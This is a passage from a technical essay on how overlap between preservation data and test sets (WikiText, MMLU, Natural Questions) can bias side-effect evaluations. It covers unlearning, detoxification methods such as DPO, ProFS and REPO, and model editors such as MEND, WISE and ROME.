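| tinyMMLU | MMLU | 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions | Maia Polo and colleagues |

WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 draw on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. Merity and colleagues extracted 28,595 articles (23,805 Good and 4,790 Featured), which is exactly the number in WikiText-103's three splits combined. WikiText-2's training articles must therefore be among the 28,475 in WikiText-103's training set. Someone who uses WikiText-103 as retain data and tests on WikiText-2 is testing on another split of the same corpus. A complete copy of Wikipedia would be worse preservation data, because it would normally contain the test articles.

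zsRE, Natural Questions and CounterFact all lead back to Wikipedia or Wikidata as well. If a researcher edits facts from zsRE and checks for damage with Natural Questions, the wording of the questions changes much more than the knowledge behind them. The sharing is only partial, though. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019), a reading-comprehension competition, classes the queries in Natural Questions as independent of the passages that answer them. It does not class SQuAD, whose crowdsourced questions also concern Wikipedia passages, that way. Its version of Natural Questions also has 12,836 development questions, against 7,830 in the original release, so the name alone does not identify the test.

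MMLU is harder to trace because students gathered its questions from whatever was freely available, not from a single corpus. The reported number of test questions also varies. The original paper gives 14,079, but *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives 14,042. A difference of 37 questions will hardly change an accuracy score, but it means that two papers can report on "the MMLU test set" while using slightly different sets.

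### Looking for shared documents

Comparing document identifiers is the easiest check. If both datasets record page titles or web addresses, a lookup finds the documents that appear in both. Identifiers can also keep the same document out of both sides of a new split. MRQA, for example, divided its data by passage so that no passage appeared in both the development and test portions. The lookup can miss text that appears at two addresses, and it is impossible if nobody recorded the identifiers. It also finds no overlap between two clean splits of one corpus, even though both come entirely from the same source.

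For one of their detoxification methods, Gehman and colleagues continued training GPT-2 on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in OpenWebText. They made sure that none of these had supplied a sentence to RealToxicityPrompts. To check for side effects, they measured perplexity on an unreleased test portion of WebText, the original OpenAI corpus that OpenWebText imitates. They couldn't compare the web addresses of the training and test documents because WebText has none.

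They measured the overlap between the two corpora by searching for near-duplicates instead. The search reduces each document to its set of five-character sequences, called shingles, and compares two sets *A* and *B* by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Comparing eight million documents with eight million others in this way would take far too long. The search therefore uses MinHash, which gives each document a short signature. Similar documents tend to have similar signatures, so the search computes the exact similarity only for pairs whose signatures suggest a match. With a threshold of 0.9, Gehman and colleagues found at least 2.3 million WebText documents in OpenWebText, or about 29 per cent.

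Gehman and colleagues' tuning documents were about 2 per cent of OpenWebText. If those documents are typical, and the perplexity test documents overlap with OpenWebText at the same rate as the rest of WebText, only about one test document in 180 has a near copy in the tuning data, so copying is a minor concern. But OpenWebText and WebText both consist of pages that Reddit users had linked to, so their sources overlap almost completely. Perplexity rose from 18.04 to 18.57, or 0.029 nats, and Gehman and colleagues concluded that the lower toxicity had not weakened the model. The result is good evidence for that conclusion on web pages of this kind. Tuning may have improved the model's predictions on such pages only slightly, since GPT-2 had already trained on similar ones, but the test didn't measure how the model fared on other text.

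A high threshold also misses excerpts. If a test passage has 100 distinct shingles and comes word for word from an article with 1,000, the similarity is 100/1,000, or 0.1, and the search rejects the pair even though the article contains the whole passage. For short test items, it is better to measure what share of the test text occurs in the intervention data, regardless of what else the data contain.

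### Counting shared word sequences

N-gram matching asks that question. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. For a test text *T* and intervention data *D*:

$$\text{overlap}_n(T,D) = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } T \text{ that also occur in } D}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } T}$$

The 1.63 per cent overlap between WikiText-2's test set and GPT-2's training text was a figure of this kind, with *n* = 8.

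Suppose the intervention data contain "the museum opened in 1793 with 537 paintings", and a test sentence reads "the museum opened in 1793 and closed in 1796". Three of the test sentence's seven three-word sequences also occur in the intervention data ("the museum opened", "museum opened in" and "opened in 1793"), an overlap of 43 per cent. With five-word sequences the overlap is one in five, and with eight-word sequences it is zero. Short sequences match stock phrases that any two English texts might share, while long ones miss copied text that has had a few edits. An overlap rate therefore gives readers very little information unless the paper also reports the sequence length, *n*.

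Matching word sequences misses reworded text at any useful sequence length. For example, "The gallery first admitted visitors in 1793" states the same fact as the intervention text but shares no three-word sequence with it.

A more serious problem is that n-gram matching misses shared genre. Two Wikipedia articles about different rivers may have no long sequence in common, yet tuning on one can still bring an adaptation gain on the other. For two splits of WikiText, n-gram matching will give an overlap near zero. That is a correct count of copied text, but it doesn't measure the adaptation gain or protection.

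Text searches also miss generated continuations. When a model continues a Wikipedia sentence, the continuation is new text, so searching for it in Wikipedia finds nothing. A search for the prompt may fail too, depending on how the software divides up the text. RealToxicityPrompts' prompts average 11.7 words, so a 13-word search cannot match a prompt of average length, even if the intervention data contains all of it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reports that the same prompts average 15.2 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, so a 13-token search might find them.

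### Comparing meaning and tracing prompts

Embedding similarity deals better with rewording. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and the auditor compares two vectors *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Passages with similar meanings should score close to 1, so the two sentences about the museum's opening would probably score high. The auditor can find the most similar intervention passage for each test item and read the highest-scoring pairs.

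A search for similar meaning can miss a shared source or suggest one that doesn't exist. A forum post and an encyclopaedia entry about the same earthquake may score high although they come from unrelated collections, while entries about an earthquake and a violinist may score low although they come from the same encyclopaedia. The scores also have no natural cut-off, so it helps to compare them with the scores of passages on the same subjects from an unrelated corpus. If the test items are no closer to the intervention data than those passages are, the search has found no sign of paraphrased copies, though the test items and the intervention data could still share a style.

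For synthetic data, the best check is prompt lineage, a record of what went into the generator. For the toxicity pairs built from WikiText-2, this record reveals a connection that would not be visible in the finished continuations. The DESTEIN pairs for GPT-2 large have no prompts to trace, so the source to check is GPT-2's own training data, which came from the same kind of web pages as RealToxicityPrompts. Zhu and colleagues' synthetic textbooks started from little more than the name of a subject. GPT-4o-mini divided the subject into 10 subfields, wrote 800 bullet points for readers at four levels, and expanded each into five chapters. A lineage record can show that no test passage served as a prompt, but not what the generator had memorised from its own training data, which for a commercial model is generally not public.

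### How far to trust a clean result

Even a perfect duplicate detector could miss bias from shared data. The TWLA results showed that this bias can depend on the choice of dataset and hardly at all on which passages are used, so the corpus name in the provenance record is better evidence of whether a test is biased than an overlap score of zero.

An auditor can directly measure how reliably a detector finds copying by planting exact copies, paraphrases and continuations of test passages in the intervention data and counting how many it finds. The results for each type should be reported separately, since a detector that finds exact copies may still miss paraphrases. Even if the detector finds all of 60 planted paraphrases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The planted paraphrases should also resemble those likely to occur in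 practice, or the detector will appear more reliable than it is.

### An example of selection overlap

Comparing the training data with the test items cannot reveal selection overlap, because the test items may never have entered the training data. The evidence is in the researchers' description of how they chose their settings. Zhu and colleagues' August 2025 study describes this clearly enough to follow.

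They unlearned biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels from two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, using three methods. For each combination of model, method and forget set, they ran a grid of settings and scored every run by

$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

*S*<sub>*f*</sub> is the percentage change in accuracy on questions about the forgotten subject. This accuracy should fall. *S*<sub>*r*</sub> is the average percentage change on three tests of general ability: tinyMMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). They ran the three best configurations on full MMLU and reported averages over the three. The reported score used full MMLU instead of tinyMMLU but kept GSM8K and TriviaQA.

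In one biosecurity run on Mistral, for example, accuracy on the forgotten subject fell by 58.5 per cent, from 0.675 to 0.280, and general ability rose by 0.27 per cent, giving a score of about 29.4. Two of the three tests used to measure general ability were also used in picking the winning configurations.

The study avoids the most obvious kind of source overlap, since its retain set was WikiText and none of its side-effect tests is WikiText perplexity. Two steps also limit the selection overlap, though Zhu and colleagues present them simply as their procedure. The more effective one is the switch from tinyMMLU to full MMLU. The 100 tinyMMLU questions make up only 0.7 per cent of the full test, so a configuration that did well on them by chance gains almost nothing from them in the final figure. Some bias could remain if the search selected settings that happen to suit MMLU's style of question.

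Averaging the top three configurations does little to correct the bias from selecting them by their scores. For one of the methods, RMU, the listed settings give 18 combinations, or 72 if each of the four random seeds counts as a separate run. If all 72 were equally good and differed only through independent measurement error, the best would look about 2.4 standard deviations better than it really was, and the average of the best three about 2.1. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of the bias in the study, because real configurations differ in quality and are tested on the same questions.

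We can't tell from the reported results how large the bias was, though one result looks suspicious. When Zhu and colleagues unlearned biosecurity from Mistral using a method called representation rerouting and the filtered forget set, its score fell by 10 per cent on GSM8K and 5 per cent on TriviaQA, but by 52 per cent on full MMLU, to 0.286, where guessing would give 0.25. We would see this pattern if selection had hidden damage on the two reused tests. It could also be spillover from unlearning, because the biosecurity test is multiple-choice like MMLU. The pattern also isn't consistent. With RMU and the expert forget set, Llama3 lost 12 per cent on GSM8K and only 6 per cent on MMLU.

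tinyMMLU may also have been a poor guide during the search. It predicts a model's full MMLU score to within about two percentage points on average, according to Maia Polo and colleagues, who picked its questions using the answers of earlier models. They warn that one way of doing this, grouping questions by which models got them right, can be unreliable for a model that specialises in one field. An unlearned model, with a hole in its knowledge of biology, may be unusual in a similar way. Even before unlearning, Mistral scored 0.642 on tinyMMLU in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 0.596 on full MMLU.

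The search could easily have used MMLU's 1,540 validation questions, which the benchmark's makers set aside for choosing hyperparameters, along with GSM8K and TriviaQA questions outside the reported sets. The three final tests would then have played no part in the selection.

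## Checking a detoxification claim

Three papers describe detoxifying GPT-2 with the same toxic and harmless text pairs, and all three use WikiText-2 perplexity as evidence that the model still works normally. Lee and colleagues made the 24,576 pairs in 2024 and used them for DPO. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, used a few hundred of them to edit GPT-2's weights without training. In February 2026, Sepahvand and colleagues trained on the pairs with a new objective. The pairs were built from WikiText-2 sentences, so all three papers have source overlap. How much this overlap matters depends on how each method uses the Wikipedia text.

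### Where the pairs came from

Each pair starts with the opening words of a WikiText-2 sentence. For the harmless version, GPT-2 continued the sentence by choosing the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding). For the toxic version, Lee and colleagues used PPLM, a technique that attaches a small classifier to the model and shifts the model's internal activations at each step towards text the classifier scores as toxic. One prompt begins "A television advertisement, featuring". The harmless continuation is about an advertisement with Donald Trump Jr., and the toxic one is a crude description of a rapper.

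So only the first few words of each text come from Wikipedia. The harmless texts can't have been extracted from WikiText-2, although Uppaal and colleagues describe them that way. The television example refers to "President Trump", and WikiText-2 dates from 2016, before he took office. A model that learns to imitate the harmless texts is therefore mostly learning to imitate GPT-2, which limits its adaptation gain on real Wikipedia articles.

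None of the three papers states which split of WikiText-2 supplied the prompts. Uppaal and colleagues measured perplexity on the development (validation) split, and the other two papers don't name the split they tested on. If the prompts came evenly from all 720 articles, about one in twelve, or some 2,000, would come from the 60 test articles, but none would if they came only from the training articles. Lee and colleagues released the pairs, so anyone could search each split for the prompts and see whether the test text was used.

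### Tuning with DPO

The DPO loss compares the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, with a frozen copy of the original, π<sub>ref</sub>:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid w)}\right)\right]$$

Here *w* is the Wikipedia prompt, *y*<sub>+</sub> the harmless continuation and *y*<sub>−</sub> the toxic one. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to the two ratios, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Every probability in the formula is that of a continuation given the prompt. The loss doesn't reward predicting the prompt itself, so DPO doesn't directly train the model to predict Wikipedia's wording better. It could still help preserve the model's performance on Wikipedia text, because the loss compares the model with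 the original only on continuations of Wikipedia prompts.

Training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs. Perplexity rose to 23.34, and the F1 score on Wikipedia sentences went from 0.193 to 0.195. Lee and colleagues also found that the weights had hardly changed, with every parameter vector keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Those small changes cut the toxicity score by more than half, so their size doesn't guarantee that their other effects on behaviour were small.

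A later experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that WikiText-2 perplexity can stay almost the same when a model's behaviour changes substantially. To test their account of how DPO works, they multiplied seven of the detoxified model's "key vectors" by ten. A key vector determines which inputs activate a particular neuron, and these seven belonged to neurons that promote toxic words. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above that of the original model. Perplexity went from 23.34 to 23.30 and F1 stayed at 0.195, presumably because encyclopaedia articles seldom activate those neurons. A toxicity test could detect this change, but an unintended change to some other kind of text could have just as little effect on WikiText-2 perplexity, and nobody would have a dedicated test for it.

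Adaptation gain probably doesn't explain why perplexity stayed low after DPO. In a test of mislabelled data, Uppaal and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium by DPO on 500 pairs with half the labels reversed. This is close to a sham intervention, a control run that keeps the data and training steps but removes the part meant to change the target behaviour. If the pairs brought an adaptation gain, perplexity should have fallen below the original model's 29.70. It was 29.95, against 29.78 with correct labels, and all three figures lie within the variation between runs. However, damage could have cancelled a gain of the same size, and 500 pairs is far fewer than the 6,000 in the original study. The experiment also provides no evidence about protection.

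### Editing with ProFS

Uppaal and colleagues call their method ProFS, for Projection Filter for Subspaces. It looks for directions in the model's internal representations that distinguish toxic text from harmless text, then deletes them from the weights. The procedure runs the pairs through the model, collects one vector per text at each layer, and subtracts the harmless vectors from the toxic ones:

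$$T = (X_{\text{toxic}} - X_{\text{harmless}})\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\|\mu\|^2}\right), \qquad W_{\text{edited}} = (I - P)\,W$$

The vector μ is the average of the harmless texts' vectors, and the bracket containing it is the centring step, which removes anything that lies along that average. A singular value decomposition of *T* then finds the directions along which the pairs differ most. *P* is the projection onto the top few of these directions (two for GPT-2), and the last step removes them from the weights *W* of the model's upper layers.

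Uppaal and colleagues assume that each text's vector is the sum of four parts: one for very frequent words, one for toxicity, one for the topic, and noise. The two texts in a pair share a topic, so subtracting one vector from the other cancels the topic part. It doesn't cancel the frequent-word part, because one text may use commas and "the" more often than the other. Without centring, this may well be the largest difference between the two halves, and the edit would remove the model's ability to write basic English.

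Without centring, perplexity on the WikiText-2 development split rose from 29.70 to 94.89, and the model wrote nonsense. Its toxicity score was also the lowest in the comparison, at 9.91 per cent, against 26.83 per cent with centring. With centring, perplexity rose to 32.50, an increase in loss of 0.09 nats.

This counts as source overlap because the vector μ is a kind of preservation data computed from texts that began as WikiText-2 sentences, and the side-effect test is also WikiText-2. But the protection μ brings is probably not specific to Wikipedia. When Uppaal and colleagues computed μ from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of web text, the tokens closest to it were punctuation and words such as "and", "the" and "in". They also found that the averages of toxic and harmless texts point in almost exactly the same direction. It seems that any ordinary English text would give much the same μ,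 so centring should help on forum posts about as much as on encyclopaedia articles.

The choice of test is a bigger worry than the centring step. In the web-text sample, the words closest to the second-largest toxic direction included "damn", "stupid", "really" and "kinda", and the last two are just casual English. If the pairs give similar directions (the paper reports that they vary little between samples), the edit partly removes something the model uses for informal writing. Wikipedia articles contain very little informal writing, so a perplexity of 32.50 on them is almost no evidence of how the edited model would handle a chat between friends.

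### Erasing representations with REPO

Sepahvand and colleagues named their method Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization, or REPO. It trains a small network, the discriminator, to guess from the model's internal representation of each token whether the text is toxic or harmless. At the same time it trains the language model to make that guess impossible. To stop the language model from achieving this by ruining all its representations, REPO adds a penalty for departing from the original model on harmless text:

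$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|s_r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_r|}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{t}(s_r)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta}^{t}(s_r)\big)\right]$$

The sequence *s*<sub>*r*</sub> is the prompt followed by the harmless continuation, and the sum covers every position, including those in the prompt. For instance, the penalty discourages any change in the probabilities of the next word after "A television". WikiText-2 perplexity depends on the same kind of probabilities, although the test uses much longer passages. Of the three methods, REPO has the most direct way to protect its perplexity score.

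The paper nevertheless groups its "neutral" WikiText-2 with RealToxicityPrompts as out-of-distribution data. The label fits RealToxicityPrompts but not WikiText-2.

Perplexity for GPT-2 small rose from 28.04 to 28.23, or 0.007 nats. This tiny change is roughly what one would expect from a penalty that worked as designed. It is good evidence that REPO barely changes the model's behaviour on Wikipedia. Although the result looks better than the DPO figure, it is weaker evidence about the model's behaviour on other text.

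Despite the source overlap, the perplexity test still detected some side effects. One baseline trained GPT-2 small with cross-entropy on the harmless texts alone, and its perplexity rose to 45.77. (The paper's prose gives this figure as 34, which the results table lists for a different baseline, SURE.) The likely cause is that GPT-2 had generated those texts by greedy decoding, always selecting the most probable token, so training on them makes its top choices even more probable. Real articles often continue with the second or tenth most probable token instead. If training raises the top token's probability from 0.4 to 0.7 and halves that of the token that actually follows, from 0.1 to 0.05, the loss on that token rises by 0.69. REPO's penalty avoids this problem because it preserves the whole distribution, not just the top choice.

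The table converts the three papers' perplexities into changes in loss.

| Model and method | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, DPO, about 6,000 pairs | 21.7 | 23.34 | 0.073 |
| GPT-2 medium, DPO, 2,000 pairs | 29.70 | 29.86 | 0.005 |
| GPT-2 medium, ProFS | 29.70 | 32.50 | 0.090 |
| GPT-2 medium, ProFS without centring | 29.70 | 94.89 | 1.16 |
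| GPT-2 small, REPO | 28.04 | 28.23 | 0.007 |
| GPT-2 small, SURE | 28.04 | 34.04 | 0.194 |
| GPT-2 small, cross-entropy | 28.04 | 45.77 | 0.490 |

The first two rows use the same original model and dataset, yet their baseline perplexities differ by eight points. The dataset split, the context length and the handling of WikiText-2's odd formatting can all shift perplexity, and the papers give too little detail to tell which of these caused the gap. Only changes from a paper's own baseline are worth comparing, and even those need care, partly because the two DPO runs differ in strength. The one with 2,000 pairs reduced toxicity by only about a quarter.

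The cross-entropy row also shows that F1 is a coarse measure. Perplexity rose by 63 per cent, but F1 fell only from 0.193 to 0.186. The unchanged F1 after DPO therefore adds very little evidence beyond the perplexity result.

### The authors' other evidence

Two of the papers also ran tests that draw little or nothing from Wikipedia. Uppaal and colleagues applied ProFS to four larger models and gave each one seven standard tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge. One of the tests, BoolQ, does take its passages from Wikipedia. The largest drop in average score was for Mistral 7B, from 64.23 to 63.59, while OPT-6.7B and GPT-J improved slightly. This is decent evidence that the edit does not seriously reduce such models' ability to answer questions.

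For GPT-2 medium, they also used a larger model, GPT2-XL, to score the text each version wrote in response to RealToxicityPrompts. The perplexity of that text was 18.51 for the original, 18.97 after DPO and 19.03 after ProFS. Neither the prompts nor the scored text came from Wikipedia, so this check has no obvious source overlap. It shows that the edited model still writes fluently, in the sense that its output is predictable to another GPT-2 model.

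Sepahvand and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-2B on MMLU. Its accuracy was 0.418 before the intervention, 0.422 after REPO, and between 0.411 and 0.423 after the four other methods they compared. With about 14,000 questions, the sampling error of each score is around 0.004, so a large loss of question-answering ability is very unlikely.

None of these question-answering results covers GPT-2. Sepahvand and colleagues reasonably left the GPT-2 models out because small models score close to chance on MMLU, but as a result, the models with the most detailed perplexity results have no benchmark results. The interventions also differed between models. REPO changed all the weights of the GPT-2 models, whereas for Gemma-2B it used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. ProFS removed two directions from GPT-2 and ten from the larger models. Good results for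 Gemma or Mistral make serious damage to GPT-2 less likely, but they don't rule it out, because both the models and the interventions were different.

### What the tests left out

None of the three papers reports how well the detoxified GPT-2 models predict ordinary human writing from any source other than Wikipedia. The results show that DPO, ProFS and REPO leave GPT-2 able to predict encyclopaedic prose, and that none of them causes the sort of collapse seen without centring. They don't show whether the models became worse at dialogue, fiction, forum posts or dialect. They also can't be used to rank the methods by general damage, because REPO's penalty gives it an advantage on this test.

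Detoxification can do harm in those places because toxic text tends to differ from encyclopaedic text in other ways too. It is more informal and more often mentions the groups that people insult. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) trained five classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, one for each kind of toxicity, and used the resulting vectors to steer GPT-2 large. At each step the method picks the vector closest to the model's current state and subtracts it, unless even the closest one points the other way. The tokens nearest to the vector for identity-based hate were "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT". Subtracting this vector makes those words less likely, even though they are names of groups rather than insults.

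The toxicity score in that study fell from 0.415 to 0.089, while perplexity on the WikiText-2 test set went from 18.77 to 18.78. The overlap here is looser than in the other three papers, because discussion pages and articles belong to the same website but read very differently. A simpler possible explanation for the nearly unchanged perplexity is that encyclopaedia articles may rarely bring the model close to any of the five vectors, in which case the method would rarely have any effect on them. It might have an effect more often on a news report about same-sex marriage.

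Uppaal and colleagues ran a small check of this kind by asking a detoxified Mistral 7B to explain the origin of a common swear word and to write an educational piece on why certain slurs do harm. It did both, which suggests that the edit had not removed the model's ability to discuss these subjects along with its abusive language. Two examples are too few to show how often this is true, but the check is a good idea and few other papers have tried it.

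Researchers had documented this sort of harm several years earlier. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, from 2021, Xu, Pathak and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 in several ways and measured perplexity on separate sets of harmless text. Perplexity rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, and it rose disproportionately on text that mentioned minority groups. The researchers traced the problem to the toxicity datasets, in which dialect and identity terms often occur alongside abuse. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using a different model and partly different methods. The models in both studies are old, but the tests are still a good guide to what a perplexity score on Wikipedia leaves out.

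### Two studies with separate tests

*UniDetox* (2025) took its training text and side-effect tests from different sources. The method tunes a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, then has the original GPT-2 XL write 640 short texts, favouring words the toxic copy is unlikely to use. It then fine-tunes other models on those texts. No stage uses Wikipedia text. The side-effect tests measured the perplexity and vocabulary variety of each model's output, and its MMLU score. The number of training steps depended only on toxicity scores, so the method's MMLU results are also free of selection overlap.

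| Model | Perplexity of output, before | After | MMLU accuracy before (%) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 8.56 | 7.70 | 41.74 | 36.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.69 | 7.85 | 39.32 | 33.96 |
| OPT-6.7B | 17.30 | 10.62 | 34.36 | 30.18 |

At the higher of two learning rates, where detoxification worked best, all three models improved on perplexity but lost between 4 and 5.5 percentage points on MMLU, a large share of the margin by which they beat random guessing at 25 per cent. Their output also became less varied. In LLaMA2-7B, the measure of distinct words fell from 0.26 to 0.16. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the lower perplexity was probably a symptom of the damage, though it would have looked like a benefit if reported alone.

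As a baseline, the study also fine-tuned the same models on text that GPT-2 XL generated freely, without steering away from the toxic copy. In LLaMA2-7B, this reduced MMLU accuracy to 37.75 and left toxicity nearly unchanged, so about three quarters of the accuracy loss seems to come from training on GPT-2's text at all, steered or not. The pattern was similar in Falcon-7B, but in OPT-6.7B the unsteered text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The comparison is inexact because the baseline ran for 2,000 steps and the detoxified models for 3,000, but it suggests that generating the text with a different model might recover much of LLaMA2-7B's lost accuracy.

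In a newer study, *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of test and found a different pattern. They had a language model rewrite a hate-speech dataset in inoffensive terms, then fine-tuned four models on the rewritten text. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts fell from 0.59 to 0.16. MMLU accuracy fell from 40.89 to 38.60, and the perplexity of the model's output rose from 7.46 to 18.42. Shao and colleagues acknowledge the loss of text quality but call the effect on downstream performance negligible. That slightly understates the effect on Falcon-7B, which lost more than 4 points.

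They also ran the UniDetox method on LLaMA2-7B under their own conditions, which gave an MMLU accuracy of 38.67 and a perplexity of 7.04. The two methods do equal harm as measured by MMLU, but perplexity shows that one leaves the model slightly better than before and the other makes its output far less predictable. Source overlap can't explain the disagreement, because neither test shares a source with the training text. The tests measure different things, so a developer who ran only one would miss part of the damage.

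## Checking a model-editing claim

Most model editors use preservation data, usually in one of two ways. Some editors train on sample prompts whose answers should stay the same. Others compute a covariance matrix from a large body of text, normally Wikipedia, and choose weight changes that disturb the model as little as possible on that text. Either way, a locality score may be high partly because the test resembles the preservation data.

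### MEND's locality loss

MEND, the editor that Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trains a set of small networks to predict weight changes. Ordinary fine-tuning on one corrected answer produces a gradient, and following that gradient tends to damage other answers. MEND's networks convert the gradient into a more targeted change. They learn to do this from a large set of trial edits, using the loss

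$$L = c_e L_e + L_{loc}, \qquad L_e = -\log p_{\tilde\theta}(y'_e \mid x'_e), \qquad L_{loc} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big)$$

Here θ stands for the original weights and θ̃ for the edited ones. The first term rewards the edited model for giving the new answer *y′*<sub>*e*</sub> to a reworded version of the edited question. The second penalises any change in the model's output on a locality example *x*<sub>*loc*</sub>, a randomly chosen input. With *c*<sub>*e*</sub> set to 0.1, the locality term has ten times the weight of the edit term.

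The side-effect test measures "drawdown", the rise in perplexity or fall in accuracy on other examples. In every experiment, the drawdown examples came from the same corpus as the locality examples.

| Model | Source of edits | Source of locality examples and drawdown test | MEND's drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7B) | WikiText-103 | OpenWebText | perplexity up 0.057 |
| GPT-J (6B) | WikiText-103 | OpenWebText | perplexity up 0.031 |
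| T5-XL (2.8B) | zsRE | Natural Questions | accuracy down 0.001 |
| distilGPT-2 (82M) | WikiText-103 | Wikitext | perplexity up 0.225 |
| BART-base (139M) | zsRE | zsRE | accuracy down 0.002 |

Mitchell and colleagues did this because they wanted text representative of what each model had trained on, so that drawdown would measure the loss of abilities the model had. That works well for the T5 model, which earlier work had fine-tuned on Natural Questions, but less well for GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile, a collection that also contained program code and scientific papers.

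The data used for selection and evaluation also overlap somewhat. Training stopped once the loss on 500 validation examples had not improved for 20,000 steps, and all reported results are on the validation set. The effect is probably small, since the validation examples were used only to decide when to stop.

The overlap matters more when comparing MEND with other methods. Plain fine-tuning, which uses no locality examples, raised GPT-Neo's perplexity by 0.195. When Mitchell and colleagues added the same KL penalty to fine-tuning, the increase fell to 0.026, less than half of MEND's. The penalty also made the edits weaker. Their success rate was 0.40, compared with 0.81 for MEND, so MEND is still the better editor. But part of its advantage over plain fine-tuning on OpenWebText must come from training on OpenWebText locality examples. A test on different data, such as program code, would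 give a fairer comparison.

The T5 results may also include an adaptation gain. Every method, even plain fine-tuning, had a drawdown of about 0.001 or less on these models. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the models were not fully trained to answer questions, so each edit also gave them a little more training on the task. If so, this training could have offset some damage on Natural Questions, but it would not have offset damage on unrelated text.

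Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that their locality examples are "not challenging enough". After they edited a small T5 model to answer that Andrés Manuel López Obrador was president of Mexico, it also gave his name for the vice president. A larger T5 model, edited to answer that Opel makes the Astra, also gave Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, though it still answered correctly for the Mustang and the Jeep Wrangler. A randomly chosen question is very unlikely to be about cars when the edit is, so the loss does little to discourage this kind of error. The drawdown test also uses a random sample of questions, so it misses these errors too.

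### WISE's router

WISE, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), leaves the original weights alone. It copies one weight matrix, stores the edits in the copy, and uses a router to decide which of the two should handle each query. The router computes

$$\Delta_{act}(x) = \big\| A(x)\,(W_{v'} - W_v) \big\|_2$$

where *A*(*x*) is the input that reaches the matrix, *W*<sub>*v*</sub> is the original and *W*<sub>*v′*</sub> is the copy. If the result exceeds a threshold, the model uses the copy. The threshold is the lowest value that any of the edits produced. Below it, the model uses the original matrix and gives exactly the answer it would have given before editing.

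The router learns to distinguish edits from other queries through a loss that raises Δ<sub>*act*</sub> for edited prompts, lowers it for irrelevant prompts, and keeps a gap between the two. When the edits came from zsRE, the irrelevant training prompts and the locality test prompts both came from Natural Questions. On LLaMA-2-7B, WISE scored 1.00 for locality at every scale up to 3,000 edits.

So WISE trains on the source it is scored on. It is harder to tell whether it trains on the same prompts, because the paper's main text describes a single set of locality data, "the irrelevant data of the editing process", and doesn't separate training prompts from test prompts. An auditor could settle the question by checking the code, which Wang and colleagues released. If the prompts are the same, the perfect score shows only that the router learned its training examples, but if they differ, it is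 good evidence about trivia questions in general.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method without the router's training loss, and locality after 1,000 edits was 0.72 instead of 1.00. This comparison measures the training's protection unusually directly, but only on Natural Questions, and the training might protect other kinds of text less. In their other two experiments, the irrelevant data came from RedPajama and the Pile, much broader collections, and locality was still at least 0.93. That makes a serious failure on ordinary text less likely, although these tests also used the same source as the irrelevant data.

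WISE's design allows a simple independent check. An auditor could take the model whose router was trained on Natural Questions, run code, fiction and forum posts through it, and count how often the router sends them to the edited copy. The edits have no side effects on text that goes to the original.

### Keys, values and the covariance matrix

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit a model by changing its existing weights. ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts and spreads the change over several layers, and AlphaEdit adds stricter protection for facts that the edit should leave alone. All three treat a weight matrix *W* in the middle of the model as a lookup table. The vector that enters the matrix is a "key", *k*, and the vector that comes out, *Wk*, is its "value".

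To make the model say that the Louvre is in Rome, the editor first records the key the model produces at the last token of "Louvre". It then searches for a value that would make the model answer "Rome". If *K* holds the keys for all the facts being edited and *R* holds the differences between the new values and the current ones, the weight change Δ has to satisfy Δ*K* = *R*.

Infinitely many changes do, so the editor needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule is to pick the change with the smallest expected effect on other text:

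$$\min_\Delta \; \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta k\|^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top) \quad \text{subject to } \Delta K = R, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[k k^\top]$$

The matrix *C* summarises which directions the keys of ordinary text tend to use. ROME and MEMIT estimate it from Wikipedia articles. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives Δ*C* = ½Λ*K*<sup>⊤</sup>, where Λ holds the multipliers. Solving for Δ and substituting it into the constraint eliminates Λ:

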